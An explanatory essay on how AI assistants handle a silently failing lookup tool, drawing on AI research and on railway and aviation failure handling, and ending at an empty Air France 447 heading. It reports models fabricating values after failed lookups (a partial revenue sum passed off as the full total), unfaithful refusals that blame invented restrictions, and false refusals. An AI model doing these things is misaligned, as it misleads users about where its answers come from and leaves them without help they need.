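# What an AI assistant should do when its authoritative knowledge source goes offline

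## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Many AI assistants look something up before they answer. For example, a bank's assistant queries the account system, and a law firm's searches an index of contracts. An assistant's *authoritative source* is the database, index, search service or other tool on which it should base its answer. When the source fails, the language model that writes the answers usually keeps working and can still produce a fluent reply. Developers therefore have to decide in advance whether the assistant should stop, tell the user what failed, or answer from what the model learned in training. The choice is hardest when the assistant receives no signal that the source has failed.

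### How an assistant answers from a source

Suppose a hospital pharmacy runs an assistant for ward staff, and a doctor asks it for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) for an adult. The assistant should answer from the hospital's own list of medicines and dose limits. The model first writes a *call*, a short structured request that names the lookup tool and gives it arguments, here the drug and the patient group. The tool runs the request against the list and returns content, called the *payload*, which the model uses to write its reply. *Retrieval* means fetching records or passages and giving them to the model before it answers.

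*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) puts these steps into notation. A model receives a question *q*, a system prompt *s* (the operator's standing instructions) and a set of tools. It picks a tool τ and writes a call *c*. The tool returns the payload *z* = τ(*c*), and the model generates its reply *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. If the payload contains valid and usable data for the question, V_q(*z*) = 1; if not, V_q(*z*) = 0 and the lookup has failed. Sethi and colleagues count a model as reliable if it bases its answer on the payload when the data is valid and usable, and tells the user when the lookup has failed.

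The subscript *q* is needed because whether a payload is valid depends on the question. A record with the shelf number and pack size of paracetamol is valid for a question about stock but useless for one about dose. The database is not an input to the reply, so the model can take account of a database crash only if something in the payload or the instructions indicates it.

### What memory can and cannot supply

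The model's *parametric knowledge*, or memory, is whatever it can state from training alone, without looking anything up. Memory works best for facts that many public texts repeat and that seldom change. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested commercial web services as tools for AI models, gives a small example. One service took two-letter language codes but listed none of them in its documentation. Every model filled in codes such as *en* and *fr* correctly, because they belong to a public standard. Another service used a private vocabulary for company departments (it accepted *hr* and returned nothing for *human_resources*) and documented only one example. None of the twelve models ever chose an accepted term for the departments in the tasks.

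An AI assistant cannot supply live values or private records from memory. A flight's current status did not exist when training ended, and a bank does not publish its customers' accounts. Sethi and colleagues use the balance of a fictional account, ACCT-88213-K, as an example. If the bank's assistant cannot read the balance from the account system, any figure it gives from memory is made up.

The paracetamol question is less clear-cut. Textbooks and package leaflets commonly give an adult maximum of 4 grams in 24 hours, and a capable model can reproduce that figure from memory. But the doctor asked for the limit on the hospital's own list, which may be lower, for instance for frail or underweight patients. The two figures may well be the same for most patients, which makes it easy to substitute the general figure for the hospital's and miss the exceptions.

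### Signalled and silent failure

A *signalled failure* is a failed lookup that reports itself, for example with an error code or a timeout. In the pharmacy, the payload might read:

```json
{"status": "error", "message": "Medicines list timed out"}
```

A *silent failure* is a failed lookup that looks like a success. This is the payload that the pharmacy assistant in fact receives:

```json
{"status": "ok", "data": null}
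```

The distinction matters because models mostly report signalled failures but quite often supply a value after unsignalled ones. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a failure as silent when the call appears successful, the returned information is insufficient for the task, and nobody discloses the shortcoming to the user or the model downstream. An incomplete result with a clear note of what is missing is therefore not a silent failure.

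The pharmacy payload has several possible meanings. Paracetamol may not be on the hospital's list, it may be listed under another name that the search missed, or last night's update may have failed and left the table empty. The assistant should tell the doctor that the drug is not on the list only in the first case, because in the others that would be false. Li and colleagues describe this ambiguity as general among the web services they studied, which return HTTP status 200, the web's ordinary code for success, both when a query matches nothing and when the server cannot interpret the query.

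Tool standards provide ways to signal a failure. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification of an open standard for connecting models to outside software, shows a weather lookup that returns the temperature in New York and a field reading `isError: false`. A tool that fails can set that field to `true` and add an explanation, such as that a departure date is in the past. Faults in the request itself and server errors are reported separately, as *protocol errors*. The specification lets the surrounding software decide whether to pass these on to the model, while Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes a protocol error as one that "the model never sees". A failure can therefore be signalled to the software but not to the model, and it becomes silent if the software then gives the model an empty result.

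An empty result is only one form of silent failure. The table shows what the pharmacy lookup could return in each case, always with the status "ok".

| Form of silent failure | What the pharmacy lookup returns |
|---|---|
| Empty | No data |
| Outdated | A limit from a version of the list that the hospital has since replaced |
| Cut off | The start of the entry, without the lower limits for certain patients further down |
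| Wrong field | The usual dose, in place of the maximum |
| Filter ignored | Limits for all age groups mixed together, although the call specified adults |
| Irrelevant passages | Text on storing paracetamol, or on the limits for another painkiller |

Researchers have documented most of these in working or realistic systems. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave AI agents (assistants that carry out a task over several tool calls) deliberately damaged data. When a file read returned only half the rows, one agent added up the revenue in those rows correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as the total "across all rows". The true total was $48,750.

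Singh and colleagues audited 15 scientific databases through ToolUniverse, a collection of tools for AI systems in science, and confirmed 91 failures. The most common problem was missing fields. For example, one antimicrobial peptide database shows on its website how likely each peptide is to kill microbes, but the interface that software calls omits this figure. Because the audit targeted likely faults, its counts are weak evidence of how common silent failures are in general, but the failures show that a tool can work exactly as built and still leave out information needed to answer a question.

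Li and colleagues sent nearly identical requests to a service that searches for people by job and found that it sometimes ignored a filter. A request for vice presidents (*vp*) at companies with 51 to 200 employees, written "51,200" as the service expected, returned 28,417 people. Writing the job as *vice_president* returned none. Writing the company size as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as a request with no size filter. Every response carried the success code. Li and colleagues consider the ignored filter more dangerous than the empty result, and this seems right, because a careful reader might question an empty result but not 160,884 plausible records. They found the fault only by comparing several responses, which an assistant that makes a single call cannot do.

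A typical document search tool ranks passages by how closely they match the query and returns the best few, even if none contains the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that, unlike tools that can attach an error flag, a search tool cannot detect that it failed, so something else has to predict from the results whether they contain the evidence needed.

Sethi and colleagues add corrupted and redacted values, where something unusable replaces the answer. Their version of the account balance comes back with status "ok" and the value `#Zx!!`.

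### Halting, falling back and disclosing

To *halt* is to give no answer to the question that depended on the failed source, though the assistant may still help with everything else. To *fall back* is to answer without the intended source, using the model's memory, a saved copy of the data, or a second source such as a national medicines reference. *Disclosure* means telling the user that the source failed and what any answer is based on.

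People often list these as three alternatives, but disclosure does not compete with the other two. An assistant either answers the question or does not, and in both cases it may or may not explain what happened. For the pharmacy question, this gives four possible replies:

| | With disclosure | Without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | "The hospital's list returned no data, so I can't give you its limit for paracetamol. Please ask the duty pharmacist." | "I'm not able to give dosing advice." |
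| **Fall back** | "The hospital's list returned no data. From general knowledge, the usual adult maximum is 4 g in 24 hours. The hospital's own limit may be lower." | "The maximum is 4 g in 24 hours." |

The halt with disclosure is a case of *abstention*, which means replying that one does not know or cannot answer. The reply beside it in the table also withholds the dose, but it blames a restriction that does not exist. This is an *unfaithful refusal*, which means declining for an invented reason when the real reason is that a tool failed. No wrong dose reaches the patient, but the doctor now believes that the assistant never answers such questions, and so has no reason to try again later or report the fault.

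*Fabrication* means presenting as fact a value that the source did not return. "The maximum is 4 g in 24 hours" is fabrication even if it is true, because the doctor will take the figure for the hospital's own limit. Li and colleagues recorded a real case in which a model was asked how many engineers work at US companies. Its tool returned nothing, and the model answered 5 to 7 million from memory without indicating that the figure came from outside the data.

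The same table covers the account balance, but with fewer entries. Sethi and colleagues give four sample replies to the corrupted payload. In an honest report, the assistant explains that the account service returned an unreadable value. In an unfaithful refusal, it claims that it cannot access balances, although it has a tool for that. In a fabrication, it states a balance of $4,182.30. In a hedged reply, it passes on `#Zx!!` with a warning that the value may be corrupted, which gives the customer nothing usable. The assistant cannot supply the balance from memory. The only fallback worth offering is a saved copy, such as yesterday's closing balance with its date, and if there is none the assistant has to halt.

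An assistant might also tell the doctor that the list is unavailable when the payload did contain the limit. This is a *false refusal*, as is refusing to answer in such a case without mentioning any failure. Making an assistant more cautious about silent failures risks producing more false refusals, so both kinds of error need counting.

### Terms from engineering

Engineers named planned responses to failure long before AI assistants existed. When something breaks, a *fail-safe* system moves to a state where it does little harm, often by stopping. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault, typically because a spare component takes over. However, *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving used such terms widely, without definitions and in partly ambiguous ways.

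Halting is a fail-safe choice for an assistant only where going without an answer is safe. A doctor who can telephone the pharmacist loses a few minutes, but at night, with nobody to ask, halting could delay treatment. A working second copy of the list would make the assistant fail-operational, but falling back to memory does not, because the doctor wanted the hospital's limit and memory does not contain it.

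*Graceful degradation* is a middle course between stopping and carrying on as normal. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) describes it as a controlled reduction in what a system does as more of its parts fail, instead of a general breakdown. For example, an online shop whose recommendation service is down can still show customers their orders. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, a guidance page from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, recommends that developers keep an application's core function going with slightly stale data, alternate data or no data. It also advises that fallback strategies should generally be avoided, and that any path taken after a failure needs testing and should be much simpler than the normal one. A model's memory is an unusual fallback by this standard because it is available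 even if nobody planned to use it, so it may be used without having been tested.

A *degraded mode* is a more restricted way of operating, planned in advance for when a normal source or system is unavailable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) includes a signal to users in its description of degraded mode. An assistant that quietly switches to memory reduces its service without giving that signal.

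The same taxonomy uses "silent failure" in a different sense from AI researchers. Avizienis et al. use the term for a component that delivers no output at all, and call a system *fail-silent* if it fails, to an acceptable extent, only in that way. Engineers often want this behaviour, because a component that stops sending cannot send anything wrong. AI researchers use "silent failure" for a hidden failure, which the taxonomy calls an "unsignaled failure". If the pharmacy's database were fail-silent, it would stop responding when it broke, the lookup would time out, and the assistant would know from the timeout that something was wrong. Instead, the database in the example kept responding with "ok" and no data.

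## How railways operate when signalling information is lost

Railway engineers try to build signalling that cannot break and still report "ok", as the pharmacy's database did. Their basic rule is that equipment should stop trains when it fails. For example, a track circuit detects trains by passing a small current through the rails of one stretch of line, which holds a relay (an electrically operated switch) in position. When a train enters the stretch, its wheels connect the two rails, the current bypasses the relay, and the relay drops and turns the signal at the entrance red. A cut cable or a dead battery also cuts off the relay's current and turns the signal red, so the signal stays green only while there is constant evidence that the line is clear.

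Some faults, called *wrong-side failures*, break the rule and leave trains free to run into danger. At Clapham Junction in London in December 1988, a wiring fault kept a signal from turning red while a train stood on the line ahead, and another train hit the standing train. *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), a paper from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), treats wrong-side failures as the main remaining signalling risk because one can let several trains continue towards danger. ORR also thinks staff may miss some of them. At many signal boxes, a signaller notices that a track circuit has failed to detect a train only by looking at the right part of the panel at the right moment. Newer systems can raise an alert when track circuits operate in an unexpected order, such as when a train seems to vanish between two stretches of line.

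### Getting trains moving again

Stopping the trains removes the immediate danger but leaves passengers on board and more trains queuing behind. Most railway companies therefore have procedures for running trains while the equipment is still broken, known as *degraded working*, the railway's form of degraded mode. The signaller talks to the driver, gives permission for a particular movement and states its limits, and both follow the rule book.

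ORR considers degraded working "inherently less reliable in controlling risks". It has few engineering controls, so safety depends on people following the procedure and understanding each other. The period after a fail-safe stop is therefore often riskier than normal running. ORR wants railways to avoid degraded working as far as possible, for example by monitoring equipment remotely and repairing it before it fails.

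Drivers can also skip the procedure. Britain's Train Protection and Warning System can brake a train that passes a red signal, but the driver can then reset the equipment and continue without the signaller's authority, which the industry calls "reset and go". The latest version of the equipment reduces this risk.

### When the radio messages stop

The European Train Control System (ETCS) sends instructions to a screen in the driver's cab. On *level 2* lines, a computer called the *radio block centre* sends each train a *movement authority* by radio. This is permission to run as far as a given point, with the speeds allowed on the way. That point is called the *end of authority*, which a glossary from the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF, 2019) defines as the place where the train's target speed is zero. Equipment on the train applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or is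 about to run past that point.

If the messages stop, the train still has its last movement authority but can no longer receive changes to it, such as a shorter authority or an emergency stop. ETCS limits this risk with a timer. The European Railway Agency's *T_NVCONTACT* defines the limit as the maximum time without a safe message from the radio block centre before the train reacts. Each country sets its own value. In Germany it is 40 seconds, according to DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022), a list of settings from the company that then ran the German network. A train at 200 km/h covers about 2.2 km in that time.

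According to the German list, the timer runs from when the radio block centre *created* the last message received, so an old message that arrives late does not make the contact look recent. The reaction does not apply in a *radio hole*, an area where the railway expects silence because it has identified in advance that there is no coverage.

The railway also decides in advance how the train will react. The European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of its driver's handbook, lists three possibilities: the equipment can trip the train (make an emergency stop), apply the ordinary service brake, or do nothing. Germany has chosen the service brake. If the equipment trips or brakes the train, the driver's screen shows "Communication error". A separate symbol shows that the radio connection has been lost.

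Once the train has stopped after a service brake application, the driver informs the signaller. The brake releases when the train is at a standstill or when a new, consistent message arrives. If no new authority has arrived by the time the train stops, the equipment shortens the old one to the train's current position. The driver then needs the signaller's permission to go forward.

The European Railway Agency's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)* sets out a stricter procedure for a trip. The driver must assume the situation is dangerous. Once the train has stopped, the driver acknowledges the trip on the screen, which releases the emergency brake, but may not continue without European Instruction 2, a standard order from the signaller. The start button also stays disabled until the train has valid data and a radio session, with no emergency stop pending. If the radio still isn't working, the driver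 and signaller must use the separate procedure for passing an end of authority.

### Who is responsible in each mode

ETCS has several operating modes, which differ in how much the equipment checks and how much it leaves to the driver. In *full supervision*, the normal mode, the equipment has a movement authority and the track and train data it needs. The driver drives while the equipment continuously checks the train's speed and stopping point.

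*On sight* mode is for track that may be occupied. The train still has authority to move, but under the European Railway Agency's *On Sight (OS)* the driver is responsible for checking whether the track is clear and must go slowly enough to stop within the visible track. If the driver does not acknowledge the change of mode within five seconds, the system applies the service brake.

In *staff responsible* mode, the driver moves the train on their own responsibility, normally after the signaller has authorised it. The European Railway Agency's *Staff responsible (SR)* requires the driver to check that the track is free and that the points (the movable rails at junctions) are in the right position. The driver also runs on sight, unless the signaller establishes that the track is free and grants an exemption. The equipment still enforces a speed ceiling and prevents running in the wrong direction.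 It can also enforce a maximum distance, tripping the train if the driver exceeds it.

In *trip* mode, the driver has no responsibility for the train's movement. Responsibility returns in stages after the driver's acknowledgement.

The agency's handbook refers to national values for the speed ceilings and gives no figures. *List of National / Default Data*, a table in Czech and English, lists the system's defaults alongside the Czech values. The table below adds the German values from DB Netz.

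| Mode | Who is responsible for what | Default ceiling | Germany | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | The driver drives, and the equipment enforces the speed and stopping point | Speed allowed by the authority | Same | Same |
| On sight | The driver checks that the track is clear, and the equipment enforces the ceiling | 30 km/h | 40 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Staff responsible | The driver is responsible for the movement, within the signaller's permission | 40 km/h | 40 km/h, or 20 km/h on some lines | 40 km/h |
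| Trip | The equipment stops the train, and the driver has no responsibility for its movement | None: the train must stop | Same | Same |

The default speed ceiling is higher in staff responsible mode than in on-sight mode, although the equipment checks less. In the Czech Republic, where the on-sight ceiling is 100 km/h, how far the driver can see usually limits speed more than the ceiling does. Germany sets no maximum distance in staff responsible mode. The ceiling therefore backs up the driver's judgement, and each railway decides how strict to make it.

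### The Cambrian Coast line, October 2017

A contact timer detects when messages stop arriving, but it does not help if they keep arriving with something missing, as happened on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the investigation.

The line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the approaches to level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. It had no trackside signs for them, because the permitted speed on the driver's screen was supposed to reflect them. Signallers entered the restrictions in a separate computer system, GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre and showed them as flags on the signallers' screen. Restarting the radio block centre wiped them from its memory, so GEST had to send them again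 each time.

Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself as a safety response to a conflicting request from a train. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, but this time GEST did not send the restrictions. RAIB concluded that one part of the GEST program had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. The same part updated the signallers' screen, so the screen kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, with the green flags that meant they were in force.

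As their procedure required, the signallers compared the screen with a printed list of restrictions before unlocking the radio block centre, and the two matched. The software should have disabled the unlock button if the data were inconsistent, but the fault had enabled it.

The system's safety case relied on this human check. European rules required the highest of four safety integrity levels, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST met only level 2, and its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. But the upload and the display depended on the same software, so one fault could make both fail. The signallers were comparing an old copy of the data with a list of what it should be.

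The automatic checks also missed the fault. GEST tested its links to the radio block centre and to the signallers' screen every half second, and both links were working. Nothing monitored the part of the program that carried data between the two. RAIB's tests showed that the fault would have produced an "unknown exception" message, but on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the signallers' training nor the manual explained such messages.

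Three trains ran over the line the next morning without their drivers reporting a problem. *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (RAIB, 2018) describes how the fourth driver reported the fault while talking to the signaller, after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. No accident resulted. The rules required all four drivers to read about the restrictions in weekly notices, but RAIB thought that reliance on the screen might override what staff remembered from those notices. This is a reason not to count on users to catch an assistant's silent failures, even when they have the correct information elsewhere.

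Several resets failed to restore the restrictions, and signallers and drivers switched to verbal and written instructions. Eventually a technician deleted the stored data on the supplier's advice, and staff re-entered every restriction by hand. A test train then ran through the area at reduced speed while its driver confirmed that the restrictions appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50. The repair also destroyed the database and logs that could have confirmed the cause, so RAIB could only conclude that corruption was probable.

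RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to improve how it checks the safety-critical software it buys, to learn more systematically from software failures, and to save the relevant data before restoring service. It asked Hitachi STS, the successor to Ansaldo STS, to review its design process, including alerts for internal errors and protection against corrupted data, and to make sure that the radio block centre had the right restrictions after a restart. In a letter from the regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024) reported that the centre now stores these restrictions in memory that survives a restart. The change has been in use since May 2022, and tests showed that it had eliminated the failure.

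The supplier could have made this change earlier. A version of GEST on a French high-speed line had received it before the line's ETCS signalling entered service, but Ansaldo STS thought it unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen. In a statement RAIB published with the report, its chief inspector, Simon French, said, "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed and report this".

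### Britain's Degraded Mode Working System

Britain has also been developing equipment to support degraded working. Rail Engineer's *Combatting signalling failures* describes the Degraded Mode Working System, which is meant to cut the time it takes to set this up from a typical three hours to 15–20 minutes.

The system uses separate trackside equipment to read the position of the points, and disconnects them from the normal controls so that they cannot move. The signaller can then send the driver an authority to move from one named signal to another, which appears on the cab radio's screen. Before the train moves, the signaller and driver speak to confirm they have understood each other. The radio uses satellite positioning to count down the remaining distance, and an alarm alerts both driver and signaller if the train overruns its limit. The first train may cross points at up to 15 mph,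 and later trains may run at up to 50 mph.

The signaller and driver still make all the decisions. The system does not monitor level crossings, so the signaller has to find out their state and enter it. The engineers dropped an earlier plan to let it move points, because the higher safety level required would have made the system unaffordable. Rail Engineer reported that about a quarter of Britain's rail infrastructure would be suitable, and that the system might be used 200 times a year.

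The time saving is still a target. Work on the idea began in 2011, it was demonstrated on a test track in 2018, and Network Rail expected to start an operational trial towards the end of 2022. *Degraded Mode Working System Sub-group*, an undated page from RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body, still lists completing that trial as the next task. In July 2025 ORR welcomed "the development of certain systems" to assist degraded working, but it did not name any or report that one was in service.

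### What an assistant can take from the railways

The developer of the pharmacy assistant can set a timeout on each lookup in the medicines list, so that getting no response counts as a failure. As with the German timer, the assistant could also check how old the data is. If the hospital updates the list every night and the newest entry is four days old, the assistant should treat the list as offline, however quickly it responds. Checking only that the database is reachable would not reveal this problem, just as the half-second checks in Wales did not reveal the missing restrictions.

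The hospital should also decide in advance how its system will react to a failure, as a railway chooses in advance between a trip, a brake application and no reaction. The equipment on the train carries out that choice even if the driver does nothing. The nearest equivalent in the hospital is for the software around the model to block a dose answer when the lookup fails, instead of leaving the decision to the model each time.

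Restricting what the assistant may do can keep part of the service going. Without the list, it might still explain what paracetamol is for or how to reach the duty pharmacist, but not give the hospital's maximum dose. The hospital should lift the restriction only on explicit authority, from a named person or a test agreed in advance. One response marked "ok" is not enough. A better test would be to look up several medicines whose maximum doses the pharmacists know and compare the results with those doses, much as the test train confirmed the restrictions in the cab.

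The comparison breaks down because a driver in staff responsible mode can see whether the track is clear, while a model answering from memory has no equivalent check. The model is more like a driver relying on an old weekly notice, who may remember every restriction in it correctly and still miss one that came into force yesterday.

The other difference is that a stopped train is usually safe, although ETCS lets a driver reverse a short distance after a trip if an emergency requires it. Refusing to answer may be unsafe much more often for an assistant, as with the doctor who has nobody to ask at night. The developer therefore has to find out what users will do when the assistant does not answer.

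## How aircraft handle lost and misleading data

An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, as a train usually can when it loses its signalling, so aircraft designers can rarely treat a blank display as the safe outcome. For each piece of information, they consider separately what the crew could still do without it and what the crew might do if it were wrong but looked right.

### Missing and misleading displays

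*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sorts failures of aircraft systems into five classes. Failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Class | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
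| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly some injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

These are averages across all aircraft of a type. A single failure must also never be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

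The FAA's *AC 25-11B* (2014) applies the classes to cockpit displays. It calls wrong information *misleading* if the system has not flagged it and the crew would struggle to notice the error, and would therefore assume the information is correct. This is the cockpit equivalent of a silent failure. The table compares some of the FAA's example ratings.

| Information | If lost | If misleading |
|---|---|---|
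| Attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll), on both pilots' main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Altitude, on both main displays | Major to hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required engine readings, more than one engine | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Required engine readings, one engine | Major | Major |
| Heading, on both main displays | Major | Major to hazardous |
| Vertical speed | Major | Major |
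| Crew alerts | Major | Major |

Attitude displays show why the ratings for lost and misleading data can differ. If both main displays go blank in cloud, the pilots turn to the standby instrument, but they have little reason to look at it if both show the same wrong attitude. The allowed probability of misleading displays is therefore 100 to 10,000 times lower than that of blank ones. With engines, the danger is a reading higher than the actual thrust during take-off, because the aircraft may then run off the end of the runway or hit an obstacle. The FAA has debated the rating for this error many times and kept it.

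Misleading information is not always rated worse than lost information, because the ratings depend largely on what the crew has left to use or check against. For vertical speed, the two are rated equally, presumably because the altimeter also shows whether the aircraft is climbing. Losing *every* attitude display, including the standby, is also catastrophic. For heading, losing every display, including the standby compass, is worse than having misleading headings on both main displays, because the crew with misleading headings still has a working compass.

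The FAA also rates misleading procedures, such as a wrong checklist on a screen, from major to catastrophic depending on the procedure. This is the closest example to an assistant's answer.

The FAA recommends keeping misleading data off the displays by checking, where possible, whether sensor readings are valid, recent and within a plausible range. When a check fails, the display should remove the value or put an X through it so that the crew cannot use it by mistake. Human-factors guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) adds that the failure flag should appear where the missing information would have been. A processor other than the one that produced the faulty value should flag or remove it, a separation that the signalling on the Cambrian Coast line lacked.

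Some faults stay hidden for many flights. The FAA calls a failure *latent* if nobody detects it when it occurs. If such a failure could combine with another to cause a hazardous or catastrophic outcome, the manufacturer must eliminate it as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor. For those that remain, one acceptable limit is

λ × T ≤ 1/1000

where λ is the failure rate per hour and T is the number of hours the failure can stay hidden. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours would need checking at least every 100 hours.

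### Detecting errors in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation also has separate limits for missing and wrong information. *Annex 10* (2018), the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for radio navigation, uses four measures besides accuracy:

- *Integrity* is how far users can trust the information to be correct. It includes the system's ability to warn them in time when it is not.
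- *Time-to-alert* is the longest time allowed between the system going out of tolerance and the equipment raising an alert.
- *Continuity* is the probability that the service will keep working throughout an operation without an unplanned interruption.
- *Availability* is the share of time for which the service is usable.

The tolerance, called the *alert limit*, gets tighter as the aircraft approaches the ground. So does the time-to-alert.

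| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time-to-alert | Allowed risk of an error beyond the limit without a timely alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, over oceans or in quiet airspace | 7.4 km | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Category I precision approach (guided descent to a runway in poor visibility) | 40 m | 6 seconds | 1 in 5 million per approach |

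The standard allows a much higher risk of losing the signal than of an undetected error. In a Category I approach, the allowed risk of an interruption is 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds. Over an approach of two and a half minutes, that adds up to about 1 in 12,500, which is 400 times the limit for undetected errors. Availability can be as low as 99%, although at that level aircraft still need other navigation aids.

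A receiver can find some errors by comparing the satellites with one another, a method called *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring*. It measures how long each satellite's signal took to arrive and converts the time into a distance. This distance contains an error, because the receiver's clock does not exactly match the satellites' clocks. For satellite *i*, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = dᵢ(x, y, z) + c·b

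where dᵢ is the true distance from the receiver's position (x, y, z), c is the speed of light and b is the clock error. There are four unknowns, so four satellites give just enough equations to solve for them. If one of the four is faulty, the equations still have a solution, but the position is wrong and nothing reveals it. With a fifth satellite, the receiver can check whether all five distances fit a single position. If they do not, it raises an alert. With a sixth, it can leave out one satellite at a time and find the one that doesn't fit.

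The check works only if the extra measurements are independent and the satellites are well spread across the sky. If several satellites have errors that happen to agree, the receiver may find a consistent but wrong position.

### Airbus control laws

On modern Airbus airliners, computers connect the pilot's sidestick to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A *control law* is the rule the computers use to turn a stick movement into a movement of the surfaces. The computers usually also prevent dangerous manoeuvres, but they need reliable data to do this. When they lose that data, they switch to a simpler law with fewer protections. The table describes the A330.

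| Law | Typical trigger | Protections | What the crew sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None: the standard state | Limits on pitch, bank, speed and stress on the airframe, and prevention of a stall | Green marks at the pitch and bank limits |
| Alternate | Disagreement between the airspeed measurements, or the loss of several computers | The stress limit remains. Stall prevention goes, and others may go too, depending on the fault | Amber crosses in place of the green marks, and a message that protections are lost |
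| Direct | Failure of all three primary flight-control computers | None. The surfaces move in proportion to the stick | An amber instruction to trim the aircraft by hand |

In a *stall*, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. In normal law, the computers keep the wing below that angle even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back. In alternate law, the same movement can stall the aircraft, so the pilot has to respond to a stall warning.

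The Airbus design keeps the functions that the remaining data can support and shows the crew which protections are gone. But the flight control law changes immediately, without waiting for the pilots to agree, so they have to fly in the new law even if they are not ready. A train, by contrast, can brake if its driver does not acknowledge a new mode.

### Flying with known faults

Airliners often leave the gate with something broken. The *minimum equipment list* states in advance which items may be broken at departure. Each airline draws up its own list from a master list for the aircraft type, and the aviation authority approves it. For each item, the list specifies how many must still work, any restrictions on the flight, and how soon mechanics must repair it. Anything that affects airworthiness and is not on the list has to work. The crew therefore doesn't have to decide whether a broken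 part matters shortly before a delayed departure.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes a restriction of this kind in Boeing's Dispatch Deviation Guide, a manual that pilots and mechanics consult before a flight. The 737-800 has a radio altimeter on each side, which measures height above the ground by radio. Since 2004, if a radio altimeter is out of order, the guide has barred crews from using the associated autopilot or autothrottle (automatic control of engine thrust) for the approach and landing.

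This restriction applied only to faults known before departure. After the accident, the Board asked Boeing whether it should also apply in flight. Boeing replied that an in-flight checklist has to start from a fault the crew can readily identify from an alert, and this fault produced no alert. Boeing also argued that the second altimeter was there to take over if the first one failed. But the system switched to the second altimeter only when it detected that the first had failed.

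### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet, far below the aircraft's actual height. The autothrottle normally used the left altimeter, and it kept doing so because the altimeter system classed the reading as valid.

Below 27 feet, the autothrottle normally reduces thrust to idle for the landing, but this time it did so hundreds of metres up. The autopilot was using a different height reading, from the right-hand altimeter, which was correct. It kept the aircraft on its path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed fell. At first, nothing seemed wrong to the crew, because air traffic control had lined the aircraft up in a way that required it to slow down and descend anyway.

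The crew could see signs of the failure. The captain's display showed −8 feet, and both pilots' displays showed the word "RETARD", meaning the autothrottle had reduced thrust for landing. A third pilot, on board to observe, mentioned the altimeter error. But according to the Dutch Safety Board, the crew could not have known that the autothrottle was using the faulty reading, because neither their manuals nor their training explained the connection.

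The crew also missed the effects. The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet, while they were still working through the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the speed indicator changed colour and began to flash. They reacted only when the stall warning shook the control column at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled them back. The throttles were not fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled and was only about 350 feet above the ground. Nine people died and 120 were injured.

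Boeing had known of the effect. In 2004 its safety review board discussed two flights on which negative altimeter readings had made the autothrottle reduce thrust in the same way, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. Boeing's review board concluded, partly from simulator tests, that pilots had enough warnings to intervene. The Board thought an extra warning would have been justified, and recommended that Boeing and the regulators consider an audible low-speed alarm.

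Few pilots reported such faults. Two similar incidents happened on the same aircraft type at Turkish Airlines shortly before the accident, but the crews did not report them because they could not reproduce the fault on the ground. None of the 550 safety reports the airline received from its cockpit crews in 2008 mentioned the radio altimeters. When a fault comes and goes without an alert, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the equipment works.

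### Air France flight 447

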